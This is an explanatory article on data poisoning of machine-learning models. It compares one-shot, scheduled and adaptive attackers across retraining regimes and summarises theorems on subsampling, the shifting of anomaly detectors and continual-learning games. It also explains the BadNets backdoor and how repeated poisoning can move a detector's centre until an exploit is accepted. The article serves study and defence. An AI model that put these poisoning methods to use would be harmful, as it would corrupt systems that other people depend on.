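# One-shot and adaptive data poisoning: what changes when a model is retrained

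## How a one-shot attacker differs from one who keeps adjusting

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, using a collection of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam, a week of network traffic, or chatbot answers that users have rated. Anyone who can slip examples into the collection gains some influence over the parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term "data poisoning" when an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. It traces the first attacks to computer security, where researchers poisoned a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam classifier in 2008.

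Some attackers want to make the model useless for everybody, while others want it to misjudge a handful of chosen inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BadNets, a well-known case from 2017 in which the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model classifies clean images normally but puts any image with the pattern into that class. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input.

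Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker contaminates a dataset once and the developer trains on it once, but deployed models are often retrained. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, NSA (2025), lists poisoned data as one of three main data risks, along with the data supply chain and data drift. Drift is the slow change of real data away from what the model learned. It is a common reason for a data refresh, in which the developer replaces or extends the training data on a schedule and then retrains the model. Every refresh lets an attacker try again, perhaps after seeing how the last attempt affected the model. It also brings in clean data and may remove old poison. Whether a refresh helps or hurts the attacker overall depends on how the developer retrains and on what the attacker can do and see.

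### The update rule

Write θ(t) for the model's parameters at time t and z(t) for the data that arrive then. Retraining is a function that turns the current model and the new data into the next model:

θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

F is the update rule. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this form to treat poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the parameters step by step by replacing z(t). A common choice of F is gradient descent, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t)). The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on the new example. Its gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so the update moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets how far one update moves the model towards the new data.

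For a model that only estimates an average, the rule becomes very simple:

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) use this running average, with optional terms for defence, as their first test case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. Two more quantities describe an attack on it. The poison fraction ε is the share of the training data the attacker controls, and the displacement is how far poison has moved a learned quantity from its clean value.

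### Three questions inside the word "online"

Papers on poisoning usually sort attacks into offline and online. In learning theory, "online" describes a learner that updates as data arrive, but applied to an attacker it can mean at least three things, and papers do not always use the same meaning. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes "semi-online" from "fully-online" attackers only by whether harm is measured on the last model or on all of them; both attackers know the whole data stream beforehand. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) keeps the names, but its fully-online attacker knows only the past data and can inject only at positions that someone else has set. A result about "fully-online" attackers in one paper therefore need not hold in the other.

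It is cleaner to ask separately how often the attacker can inject, what the attacker observes, and on which models the harm counts.

An attacker may have one chance to poison the data or many, and the limits on each chance vary. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study an attacker who can send new traffic to a server but cannot alter what others have sent. Zhang and colleagues study one who can rewrite each arriving example, with a penalty based on the size of the change. Bose and colleagues assume that each arriving example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, as if a small share of the people who give feedback were hostile.

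Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, put no limit on the number of poisoned examples. They reason that someone who can post a hundred web pages can usually post a thousand, but cannot easily backdate them. They measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (the time from the first poisoned example to the last). If collection ends in month 10 and the poison dates from months 3 to 5, the earliness is 8 months and the duration is 3, counting both end months. The measure depends on timestamps that the attacker cannot set directly.

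What an attacker can observe ranges from nothing, to the data and the model's outputs, to the model's parameters. Security researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box", though a black-box attacker may still have query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the predictions. Either kind of attacker can be one-shot or adaptive. For example, a white-box attacker who knows every detail of the training method may get only one chance, before training starts, while a black-box attacker who knows almost nothing may try a new guess every week.

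Researchers disagree, or at least make different assumptions, about how much real attackers can see. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the current model exactly, because someone who intercepts the same network traffic can train nearly the same detector. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see the initial model, the update rule and all data so far, but not future data or the distribution that generates the data. Bose and colleagues place no limits on what the attacker can observe, partly because an attacker may be able to reconstruct hidden parameters from a prediction service. This assumption is sensible for a worst-case proof, but it makes the attacker better informed than most chatbot users.

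The last question, on which models the harm counts, determines what counts as a successful attack. If a developer trains a classifier on a stream of data and ships only the final version, only harm to that version matters. If a firm trades on a price predictor while it is still learning, the firm can lose money on every intermediate model. Poison whose effects fade before training ends therefore fails against the developer but may succeed against the trading firm.

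### Four attackers

| Attacker | When poison goes in | What the attacker knows when choosing it | Where harm usually counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot (offline) | Once, before training | The drawn clean data, if sample-adaptive; not the drawn data, if sample-oblivious | The model trained on that dataset |
| Scheduled | At several times, on a plan fixed in advance | Only what was known when making the plan | The final model or every model |
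| Adaptive | At several times, each choice made after looking | Past data, current parameters, or only the model's outputs | The final model or every model |
| Clairvoyant | At several times | The whole data stream, including its future | The final model or every model |

The table helps show what a comparison between attackers measures. The scheduled attacker has repeated access, which the one-shot attacker lacks. The adaptive attacker also gets feedback, and this is its only difference from the scheduled attacker when both make the same number of injections at the same times. Published comparisons often change both access and feedback at once, so readers can't tell which one caused the difference in results.

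A clairvoyant attacker who also knows the update rule can compute every future model before the attack begins, provided the learner makes no random choices of its own, so watching the model would add nothing. By the definitions here, the attack of Wang and Chaudhuri is clairvoyant, although Bose and colleagues, in contrasting static with dynamic attackers, count it as one that reacts to the model's behaviour. Clairvoyant attackers exist only in simulations, but they are a useful benchmark because an adaptive attacker with the same permissions cannot do better than one who also knows the future. A certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the harm that any attacker within stated limits can do, relies on similar reasoning. If the limits allow a very well-informed attacker, the bound also covers less-informed ones, though it may be far higher than the harm they could do.

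The words "adaptive" and "dynamic" have other uses that can cause confusion. A sample-adaptive attacker adapts to the clean data, not to a changing model, and acts only once. In computer security more widely, an adaptive attack is one that takes the system's defences into account, and it too can happen in a single step.

"Dynamic" is a more confusing term. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem et al., 2020) uses it for backdoors whose trigger varies in pattern and position from one input to the next. This makes the backdoor harder to detect, but an attacker can plant it once and never look at the model again. The survey by Zhao and colleagues groups these backdoors under "dynamic attacks" with PoisonRec, an attack on recommender systems that uses reinforcement learning to refine its poison based on the system's feedback. PoisonRec is adaptive in the sense of the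 table, but a varying trigger does not by itself make an attack adaptive.

### Five ways to update a model

The attacker's side is half of the comparison. The other half is what the developer does with old data and old parameters.

With a frozen dataset, the developer trains once, and neither the developer nor the attacker can try again. The other regimes all involve some kind of refresh.

A developer who retrains from scratch on accumulated data discards the old parameters at each refresh and trains a new model on everything collected so far. (F then depends on the stored data but not on θ(t).) Wang and Feizi simulate this with 71 months of HuffPost news headlines, where each month's model is trained on all the months before it. Poison stays in such a dataset, but its share shrinks as clean data is added. If an attacker controls a tenth of one month's data and then stops, the poison fraction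 falls to 1 per cent once ten months of equal size have accumulated.

A developer who retrains on a sliding window keeps only the most recent data, say the last six months. Old poison then drops out entirely, provided that each new model really does start from scratch. Until that date, though, it faces less clean data than it would in a full archive. Kloft and Laskov analyse a version with single points, where the learner is an average c of n stored points and each new point x replaces an old one, x(i):

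c′ = c + (x − x(i))/n

There are several possible rules for choosing which point to remove. Removing the oldest point means that every poisoned point stays for a fixed time, while removing a random one lets some poisoned points stay much longer.

Warm-start fine-tuning continues from the previous model. The developer takes the existing parameters and adjusts them to the new batch, often without access to the earlier batches. This is the usual setting of continual learning, the training of one model on a sequence of tasks or data batches. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the update as a compromise: the new parameters w minimise

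(average loss on the current batch) + ½‖w − w(t−1)‖²

where the second term penalises distance from the previous model w(t−1). They weight that distance by a matrix, so that the developer can hold some directions of change more tightly than others. Deleting a poisoned batch from storage does not help here, since its effect already sits in w(t−1), and later training has to wear it away.

In example-by-example learning, the model updates after every data point, as in the running average or gradient descent on a stream. An attacker can therefore act at each example, though each one moves the model only a little.

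### Timing is not the same as adapting

An attacker can gain a lot by choosing when to inject poison, even without looking at the model. Suppose a running average with η = 0.01 starts at the clean mean, 0, and receives 400 points. For simplicity, the 300 clean points are all exactly 0. The other 100 are poison points with value 1, so ε is 25 per cent.

A point followed by k others has weight 0.01 × 0.99^k in the final average, so the weights range from about 0.00018 for the first point to 0.01 for the last. If the 100 poisoned points come last, their weights add up to 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.63. If they come first, the 300 clean points that follow multiply that total by 0.99^300, reducing it to 0.03. If they are spread at random, their expected total weight is 0.25 × (1 − 0.99^400), or about 0.25.

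A plain average of all 400 points gives 0.25 in any order, because every point has the same weight. The table also includes a window of only the latest 100 points, and a column where harm is counted at all 400 successive values of the running average instead of only the last.

| Place of the 100 poison points | Ordinary average, final | Running average, final | Window of 100, final | Running average, mean over all 400 updates |
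|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Spread at random (expected) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| First 100 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Poison added late does about twenty times as much damage to the final running average as the same poison added early. If we count harm from every model along the way, early poison does more damage, because it can mislead people over 300 further updates. The attacker could fix all three schedules in advance without looking at θ, but would need to know when the average will go into use and how the learner weights old data.

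In this example, observing the current average doesn't help the attacker, because the best poison is always the largest permitted value, 1. But suppose the learner rejects any point more than 0.5 away from the current average. Poison at 1 is then rejected at the start, and the attacker does better to send θ(t) + 0.5 each time, which moves the average by 0.005 per accepted point. If no clean data arrive in between, the attacker can work out the whole sequence beforehand (0.500, 0.505, 0.510 and so on). If clean points of unpredictable value keep arriving, however, the average also becomes unpredictable. Some of the planned points then land outside the limit and the filter discards them, while others fall short of it and move the average less than they could have. An attacker who can read θ(t) before each injection avoids both problems. Feedback therefore helps to the extent that the best next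 injection depends on something the attacker could not have worked out at the start, such as the clean data still to come or a defence that changes along the way.

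## Proofs about a single dataset: what an attacker gains by seeing the data first

Knowing which clean examples the developer collected can help even an attacker who acts only once. The sample-oblivious attacker lacks this information but knows the developer's algorithm and the distribution D that clean examples come from, and shifts D to a nearby distribution D′ before anyone draws the data. The sample-adaptive attacker waits until the data exist, reads every example, and then corrupts a fraction ε of them.

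*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a deliberately artificial algorithm for which seeing the data first makes a large difference. The algorithm takes the results of fair coin tosses and outputs 1 if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, an oblivious attacker can bias the coin towards 51 per cent heads, but the count still varies by about 50 either way, so the algorithm outputs 1 about one time in a hundred. An adaptive attacker can count the heads and change at most 50 tosses, or half a per cent of the data, to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so the algorithm outputs 1 practically every time.

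The developer can prevent this by collecting, say, a million tosses and, after the attacker has corrupted them, picking 10,000 at random for the algorithm. The attacker can still shift the overall share of heads but cannot control the exact count in a subsample not yet drawn. Blanc, Lange and colleagues call this a subsampling filter, and they conjectured that it works for every algorithm and every reasonable kind of corruption. They proved the conjecture for attackers who can only add examples. They also showed that "statistical query" algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need no filter. Blanc and Valiant proved the general case in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2026; first appeared in 2024).

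### The theorem

Blanc and Valiant describe an attacker's powers with a cost function ρ(x, y), the price of changing example x into y. Leaving an example alone costs nothing, and an infinite price rules a change out. The attacker's budget is an average cost of at most 1 over the n examples:

(1/n) Σ ρ(x(i), y(i)) ≤ 1

Giving every change a cost of 1/ε lets the attacker rewrite a fraction ε of the data. If ε = 0.1, each change has a cost of 10, so an attacker with 1,000 examples and a total budget of 1,000 can make 100 changes. For an attacker who can only flip labels, changing a label has a cost of 1/ε and any other change has infinite cost. Deletion works the same way, with a blank symbol as the only permitted replacement.

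The oblivious attacker faces the same costs, averaged over draws. It may choose D′ if draws from D and D′ can be paired so that the expected cost of turning a draw from D into its partner is at most 1. Every adaptive attacker thus has an oblivious counterpart with the same powers, except that it has not seen the sample.

Now take any algorithm A that uses n examples, and wrap it in the following procedure.

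1. The developer collects m examples, where m is much larger than n.
2. The adaptive attacker reads all m and corrupts them within the budget.
3. The developer draws n of them at random, without replacement, and runs A on those.

Pick any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether the trained filter lets a certain email through. The adaptive attacker's best chance of getting a "yes" from this procedure is within δ of the oblivious attacker's best chance against A alone, for a sample size of

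m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴)

Here d is the largest number of values that one example can take after the attack, including its original value. For deletion, or for flipping binary labels, d is 2. For arbitrary rewriting, d is the number of possible examples. The O hides a constant factor that the table below omits, so the table's last column gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Examples A uses (n) | What the attacker can do to an example | Allowed difference (δ) | Examples to collect (m) |
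|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Delete it (d = 2) | 0.1 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | Delete it (d = 2) | 0.1 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | Delete it (d = 2) | 0.01 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | Replace it with any 224 × 224 colour image | 0.1 | 7 × 10²⁷ |

These numbers are useless as engineering advice. Under the formula, a developer with a trillion examples, facing an attacker who can only delete, could train on only about 120 of them. But the formula gives a sample size that is always enough, and a particular algorithm may need far fewer examples. The result matters for theory because m grows as a polynomial in n and the wrapped algorithm remains efficient if A was.

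### Why a random subsample is enough

It is easy to show that the adaptive attacker can do nearly everything the oblivious one can. The other direction is harder because some adaptive attackers produce subsamples that no single shifted distribution D′ can reproduce. Blanc and Valiant show this with a fair coin. An attacker who can change half the tosses can flip whichever side came up less often, making the whole dataset heads or the whole dataset tails, each half the time. A subsample of two is then always a matching pair, and no single coin tossed twice always gives matching pairs while landing heads and tails equally often.

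But an oblivious attacker who first chooses at random between "always heads" and "always tails" reproduces it exactly. The main lemma of the proof is that, after subsampling, some such random mixture of oblivious attacks always comes close to the adaptive attack. A mixture's success rate is the average of the success rates of the attacks in it, so at least one of those oblivious attacks must do as well as the mixture.

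To build the mixture, Blanc and Valiant group the possible corrupted datasets by the values of k randomly chosen examples. Fixing those values makes the remaining examples, taken in small sets, nearly independent of each other, as an oblivious attack requires. This requires k to be about n² ln d/δ². But a larger k makes it harder to keep each group within the oblivious attacker's budget, and the resulting error is roughly n√(k ln d/m). Setting that error to δ and substituting for k gives the n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴ in the theorem.

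### Problems where seeing the data still pays

A polynomial increase can be large, and for some problems no method avoids it. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study a test for a faint signal in noise. Given points in k dimensions from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the tester must decide whether the distribution's centre is at zero or at least a distance α away. Against an adaptive attacker, the tester needs about max(√k/α², kε²/α⁴) points. The formula for an oblivious attacker is more complicated, but when α is near 1/√k and ε is only a little smaller, the tester needs about k^1.5 points against an oblivious attacker and k² against an adaptive one. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a million points versus a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms. So with these settings, a test that needs n points against the oblivious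 attacker needs about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one.

Seeing the data helps an attacker partly because the clean points, by chance, lean slightly in some direction. An adaptive attacker, who sees the points, can add others that exaggerate or cancel the lean. An oblivious attacker has to guess the direction, and in 10,000 dimensions almost every guess is nearly at right angles to it. Canonne and colleagues confirm that this advantage remains when the adaptive attacker can only add points, so it doesn't depend on being able to delete them.

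Deletion gives a wider gap in an example from Blanc and Valiant. A lottery machine draws from an unknown subset of N possible tickets, each equally likely, and someone wants to estimate the subset's size. They can use repeated tickets, which appear sooner when the subset is small. About √N draws are enough, even if an oblivious attacker has removed half of the distribution. An adaptive attacker who may delete half the draws removes the repeats, and the estimate then takes about N draws. With a million possible tickets, that is roughly a thousand draws with the oblivious attacker and a million with the adaptive one. Since N is the square of √N, no general theorem of this kind can make m grow more slowly than about n². The best exponent is therefore between 2 and 4.

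With infinitely many possible examples, the gap can be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate from finitely many examples when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not from any finite number when an adaptive attacker does. Their adaptive attacker looks at the sample and adds points that make it look like a thinned-out sample from a different distribution. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because ln d is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived, and data stored on a computer have only finitely many possible values.

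Other problems show almost no gap. Canonne and colleagues note that estimating a Gaussian mean, as opposed to testing it, takes about the same number of points against either attacker. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) has a similar result for deciding between two known distributions. A test designed for an oblivious attacker who corrupts a fraction 2ε of the data also withstands an adaptive attacker who corrupts a fraction ε, at a similar sample size.

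The attackers being compared can also differ in more than what they know. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an attacker who corrupts randomly selected examples with one who reads the whole dataset and picks which examples to destroy. They show that, when the distribution of inputs is fixed and under a standard cryptographic assumption, efficient learners can tolerate far more corruption from the first attacker. They attribute the gap to the second attacker being able to choose which examples to remove, because Blanc and Valiant's theorem already accounts for the difference in knowledge.

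### Is it worth keeping the dataset secret?

Blanc and Valiant read their theorem as showing that private data is not much more robust than public data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, had argued that secrecy is a real defence. They studied Lasso, a regression method that gives most features zero weight, keeping only those that seem relevant. When there are many irrelevant features, one of them will usually come close to being picked by chance. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature and get it picked by adding a few poisoned examples, whereas an oblivious attacker has to guess. Deng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily wide. For a suitable problem, the oblivious attacker succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time and the informed one at least 99 per cent.

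In their simulation, with 300 examples and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker needed significantly more poison on average. Partial knowledge didn't always help much. On two noisy gene datasets, an attacker who knew half the examples could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On MNIST, a cleaner dataset of handwritten digits, the amount of poison needed fell faster as the attacker's knowledge grew.

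Blanc, Lange and colleagues reply, correctly, that Lasso would also withstand the informed attacker if it ran on a random subsample. But one of those gene datasets has 187 patients and nearly 20,000 features, and this defence would require recruiting billions more patients, which is not feasible. Developers who can collect vastly more data can get from subsampling the protection that secrecy would have provided, while those with a fixed, small dataset may gain a good deal by hiding it, at least with a method like Lasso. In the mean-testing problem, however, Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every efficient test needs as many points against the oblivious attacker as against the adaptive one. If so, secrecy doesn't reduce the data needed unless the tester can run an impractically slow computation.

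Neither secrecy nor subsampling removes poison. A random subsample contains, on average, the same fraction of poison as the full dataset. An attacker can plant a BadNets-style backdoor without seeing the clean data, and if A is vulnerable to that attack, it is also vulnerable when trained on a subsample.

### From one dataset to repeated retraining

The theorem assumes one set of independent examples from one distribution, corrupted once, with no deployed model for the attacker to watch. Part of it still applies when a model is retrained. Suppose a developer collects a fresh, independent batch every week and trains from scratch on a random subsample of it. The attacker has seen last week's model, but the theorem already allows for an attacker who knows the algorithm, the distribution and this week's entire clean batch, so the old model adds nothing useful and the bound holds each week. However,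 the allowed differences add up. To keep their total over 52 weeks to what one dataset would allow, the developer must divide δ by 52, which multiplies m by about seven million.

A similar argument covers retraining from scratch on an accumulated archive, if the developer redraws the subsample each time and the attacker's total corruption stays within budget. Testing the new models is harder. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that when an attacker has seen a whole dataset, splitting it doesn't produce independent pieces, so testing a model on a held-out piece may give misleading results. They prove that the usual method of training several models and choosing the best on held-out data can fail for this reason, and provide a more careful replacement.

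The argument fails if the attacker can see which examples the developer selects and still has time to respond. Suppose an attacker supplies a stream of numbers to a system that keeps each one with a fixed probability. Whenever the system keeps a number, the attacker makes all later numbers larger than it, and whenever the system discards one, the attacker makes all later numbers smaller. The sample then consists of exactly the lowest numbers in the stream. Few poisoners control the entire stream as this attacker does, but the example shows why the developer has to draw the subsample after the corruption is finished. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, prove that a larger sample prevents this attack. Its size must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets whose share of the stream the sample should reproduce. For a stream fixed in advance, it only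 has to grow with the VC dimension of those sets, a measure of their complexity that is often much smaller.

The argument also fails under drift, because the clean data no longer come from one distribution, and it fails when users change their behaviour in response to the model. A warm start poses a more basic problem, because the developer cannot draw a fresh subsample of the data that shaped the old parameters.

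No one appears to have extended the theorem to these cases by October 2026. Blanc, Lange and colleagues had already warned that adaptivity in online problems is a notably different notion. The nearest sequential results rely on other restrictions. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) gives a test that keeps its false-alarm guarantee even when each contamination depends on all the data so far, but the test checks a fixed hypothesis and trains no model. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) reduces adaptive sequences to oblivious ones, but only if the attacker picks each example at random from many possible values. An attacker who can submit any example has no reason to do that. Bose and colleagues study attackers who react to a changing model, and derive their bounds from the update rule instead.

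## Proofs about models that keep learning: how far poison can move them

The update rule limits how far an attacker can move a model that keeps learning, and these limits are easy to calculate for a simple anomaly detector. The detector that Kloft and Laskov study turns each web request into a point and stores the average, c, of n normal requests. It accepts a new request within a distance r of c and raises an alarm otherwise. It adds accepted requests to its training data so that it can follow gradual changes in traffic.

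Suppose an attacker has an exploit, a request that breaks into the server, and it lies outside the ball of radius r around c. The attacker can send harmless requests that lie just inside the ball, on the side nearest the exploit. The detector accepts them, c moves towards them, and the ball moves with c. After enough of these requests, the exploit may lie inside the ball.

### Moving the centre with 5n points

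Let the original centre be 0, and measure displacement towards the exploit. Suppose the attacker sends 5n points while no clean traffic arrives.

A one-shot attacker submits all 5n points together, and the detector checks them against the original ball. The best the attacker can do is to put every point at distance r, which moves an ordinary average of all the data to

(n × 0 + 5n × r)/(6n) = 5r/6 = 0.83r

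Sending more points would bring the average closer to r but never past it.

An attacker who returns after every update can use the new ball each time. If the centre has reached c, the next point goes to c + r. When the developer keeps all the data, the first such point moves the average by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on:

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(6n)] ≈ r ln(6n/n) = r ln 6 = 1.79r

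The logarithm appears because the sum is close to the area under the curve 1/x between n and 6n.

If each point instead moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, 5n points move it by 5n × r/n = 5r. This happens when the detector stores only its centre and updates it as a running average with learning rate η = 1/n. It also happens on average when the detector keeps a fixed window of n points and each new point replaces a random old one, because the expected position of the replaced point is the centre.

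A window that drops its oldest point is worse for the developer, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. Once poison fills the window, the oldest point lies about r behind the centre and the new one r ahead, so each swap moves the centre by about 2r/n. For large n, the centre moves about 9.7r in total after 5n points.

They also examine a rule that drops the stored point nearest to the new one. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, the displacement still grew linearly, and faster in higher dimensions, even though this rule keeps the stored data diverse. Points in a high-dimensional space tend to be far apart, so even the nearest one may be a long way behind the poison that replaces it.

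The same formulas give the number of points an attacker needs for a chosen displacement. When all data is kept, a displacement of D radii requires at least n(e^D − 1) points. Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential bound to Nelson and Joseph (2006).

| Displacement needed | One-shot attacker, ordinary average | Returning attacker, all data kept | Returning attacker, r/n per point |
|---|---|---|---|
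| 0.18r | 0.22n | 0.20n | 0.18n |
| 0.9r | 9n | 1.5n | 0.9n |
| 3r | Impossible | 19n | 3n |

Poisoning the model repeatedly helps an attacker greatly when the exploit lies far outside the ball, but hardly at all when it lies close. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 real types of exploit lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the ball of a detector trained on 1,000 web requests. In a separate test with 250 stored requests and the nearest-point rule, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35 per cent of the stored requests to get an exploit accepted.

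Refreshing the model a few times gives the attacker most of the benefit of updating it after every point. If the 5n points arrive in five weekly batches of n and the developer keeps all data, the displacement is r(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or 1.45r. If each week's batch completely replaces the previous one, the displacement is 5r.

### When watching the centre helps

An attacker who knows the starting centre and faces no clean traffic can achieve both the 1.79r and the 5r running-average results by following a schedule set in advance, without watching the detector. The whole improvement over 0.83r therefore comes from repeated access.

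As with the filtered running average, observation helps the attacker only when the centre is unpredictable. A window that drops random points makes the centre unpredictable even without clean traffic. Clean traffic does too, but its more important effect is to pull the centre back.

### How clean traffic limits the displacement

Suppose each arriving point is poison with probability ν, which is Kloft and Laskov's symbol for the poison fraction, and is otherwise a clean point whose average position is 0. The detector uses the running average with η = 1/n. When the displacement is D, a poison point moves the centre forward by r/n, and a clean point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

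[νr − (1 − ν)D]/n

The two effects balance when D = rν/(1 − ν). If the displacement starts at 0, its expected value approaches this limit but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov measure displacement in radii, so they write the limit as ν/(1 − ν). With 5 per cent poison, the limit is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 radii, or a distance of about 0.105 if r is 2.

Keeping all the data doesn't change this limit, but it makes the approach slower. The same balance of forces gives an expected displacement after i arrivals of

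r × ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 + i/n)^−(1 − ν)]

The table compares attackers who aim at the original ball throughout with attackers who re-aim after every update. Each column covers 5n arrivals, including the clean ones, and the results are in radii.

| Attack and update rule | All arrivals are poison | 50 per cent poison | 5 per cent poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ball, all data kept | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
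| Re-aiming, all data kept | 1.79 | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| Original ball, running average | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Re-aiming, running average | 5.00 | 0.92 | 0.052 |

At 5 per cent poison, re-aiming barely helps the attacker, because the ball never moves far enough for its new edge to be a much better target than its old one. An attacker who keeps sending points to the original edge moves the ball ν radii in the long run, while one who re-aims perfectly moves it ν/(1 − ν) radii. The ratio is 1/(1 − ν), which is about 1.05 at 5 per cent poison and 2 at 50 per cent.

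Watching the detector helps even less than this, because a scheduled attacker can re-aim using predicted centres. Kloft and Laskov prove that, in a long attack on a detector with large n, the centre's random variation around its expected path shrinks towards zero, so the predictions become accurate. This assumes that clean traffic has a stable average. If that average drifts in a way the attacker cannot predict, watching the detector becomes more useful.

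### When the detector rejects clean data

These calculations assume that the detector always accepts clean points, which Kloft and Laskov call a rather artificial assumption. As the ball moves away, some clean points fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker can move it faster.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate. If it rises above a limit α, the developer restores a safe version of the detector and stops the updates for a while. They prove that the expected displacement, in radii, is then at most

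[ν + α(1 − ν)]/[(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058, only slightly above the 0.053 from the simpler calculation.

They tested the prediction on recorded web traffic, using an exploit that lay 0.18r outside the ball. According to the formula, the attacker would need to supply 15.2 per cent of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16 per cent and failed with 14 per cent. Across the 20 exploits, the required share ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. That much traffic would be hard to supply on a busy website but perhaps easy on a quiet one.

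### What each update regime does to old and new poison

The five ways of updating a model differ in how quickly they forget poison and in how much a new poison point can change the model. With a short memory, the detector forgets old poison faster, but new poison also changes it faster. The table assumes that the attack has stopped and that the detector accepts all clean points.

| Update regime | Effect on old poison | Effect of one new poison point |
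|---|---|---|
| Frozen dataset | Stays at full strength | None |
| Archive of N points, retrained from scratch | Displacement halves after N more clean points | Moves the centre by at most about r/N, which shrinks as the archive grows |
| Sliding window of n points, retrained from scratch | Disappears after n clean points if the oldest leave first | Moves the centre by r/n, or about 2r/n under a sustained attack if the oldest point leaves |
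| Warm-start fine-tuning | Fades at a rate that depends on how tightly training holds the old parameters | Depends on the same setting |
| Example-by-example running average | Displacement halves after about 0.7n clean points | Moves the centre by at most r/n |

An archive therefore protects well against a new attack but recovers slowly from an old one. It also adapts slowly to real changes in traffic, so Kloft and Laskov think keeping everything defeats the purpose of online learning. They suggest a large window as a compromise.

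If the displacement is large, however, the detector may not recover. Suppose the attacker has moved the centre to 5r. Normal requests lie within r of 0, so they are at least 4r from the new centre, and the detector rejects them all. Even retraining from scratch would not help if the developer used the poisoned centre to filter the new data. Someone would have to notice the false alarms and restore an earlier centre.

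### A game over a sequence of tasks

Hu and Duan study warm-start training as a game between a developer and an adaptive attacker. The attacker knows the current model and sees each new task's dataset before altering it. The developer then chooses how strongly to keep the parameters near their old values in each direction, and trains the model.

The game is zero-sum. The attacker tries to raise the excess risk, which is the extra loss compared with the best single model for all tasks so far, and the developer tries to lower it. Hu and Duan ask whether the excess risk converges to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. They classify attacks in three ways:

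- **Frequency.** A frequent attacker poisons a number of tasks proportional to T. An infrequent one poisons no more than some fixed number, however large T becomes.
- **Magnitude.** A budget M limits the average squared size of the change to a dataset. Hu and Duan call it unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly or not at all.
- **Pattern.** A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise whose average is zero.

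| Frequency | Magnitude | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No provable convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No provable convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence with a detection method |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, which a suitable defence speeds up |

The impossibility proof uses a model with one parameter. Suppose the model w estimates a true value w* from one noisy observation y(t) per task. Training takes a weighted average:

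w(t) = a(t)w(t − 1) + [1 − a(t)]y(t)

The developer can choose any weight a(t) between 0 and 1. Now let the attacker add the same amount, Δ, to every observation. If m(t) is the expected error after task t, then

m(T) − Δ = a(1) × a(2) × … × a(T) × [m(0) − Δ]

If the product of the weights goes to zero, the error goes to Δ. Otherwise, the starting point always keeps some influence on the model, so the model would fail to converge even without an attack. A developer who wants the model to learn from the stream therefore has to let it learn from the poison too.

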